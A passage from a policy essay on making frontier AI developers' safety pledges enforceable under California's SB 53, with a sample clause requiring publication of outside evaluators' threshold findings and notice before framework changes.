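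Larger fines would make the problem worse if companies could still write their own duties. A campaign for larger fines should therefore also ask for minimum content in those duties, such as a measurable threshold for each danger and a named person who must withhold the model. New York's requirement for detail and its office's power to write rules are a start. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risk regardless of what they have promised.

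### Wording a pledge that a court can use

Under existing California law, campaigners can make a pledge enforceable by getting a large developer to include it in its SB 53 framework rather than only in a blog post. The attorney general can then sue the company if it breaks the pledge.

The pledge should use the law's own terms, so that nobody has to argue about what "release" means. It should also describe acts and documents, because a court can establish whether a document exists more easily than whether a company took a warning seriously. Here is one way to write the promise to publish an outside tester's warning:

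> If an outside evaluator finds in writing that a frontier model exceeds a threshold in this framework, the developer shall publish the finding before deploying the model, along with its reasons for deploying the model anyway and the name of the officer who approved the decision. The developer may withhold only details that would help someone cause serious harm, and shall describe what it withheld. The officer shall sign a statement that the published account is complete. Each deployment without the required documents is a separate violation.

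A legislator could copy this into a bill with few changes beyond replacing "this framework" with "its framework". A customer could put it in a contract and replace the last sentence with a right to cancel. The signed statement also helps a case under deception law or SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because an officer who hid a warning would have signed a false statement.

The company could still delete the clause. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time and gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the company might drop an inconvenient rule just before a launch. Campaigners should ask for the framework itself to require 60 days' notice of any change, and for the old terms to continue to cover any model the company is already testing. A company that ignored the notice period would arguably be breaking the framework still in force,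 and the attorney general could sue over that too.
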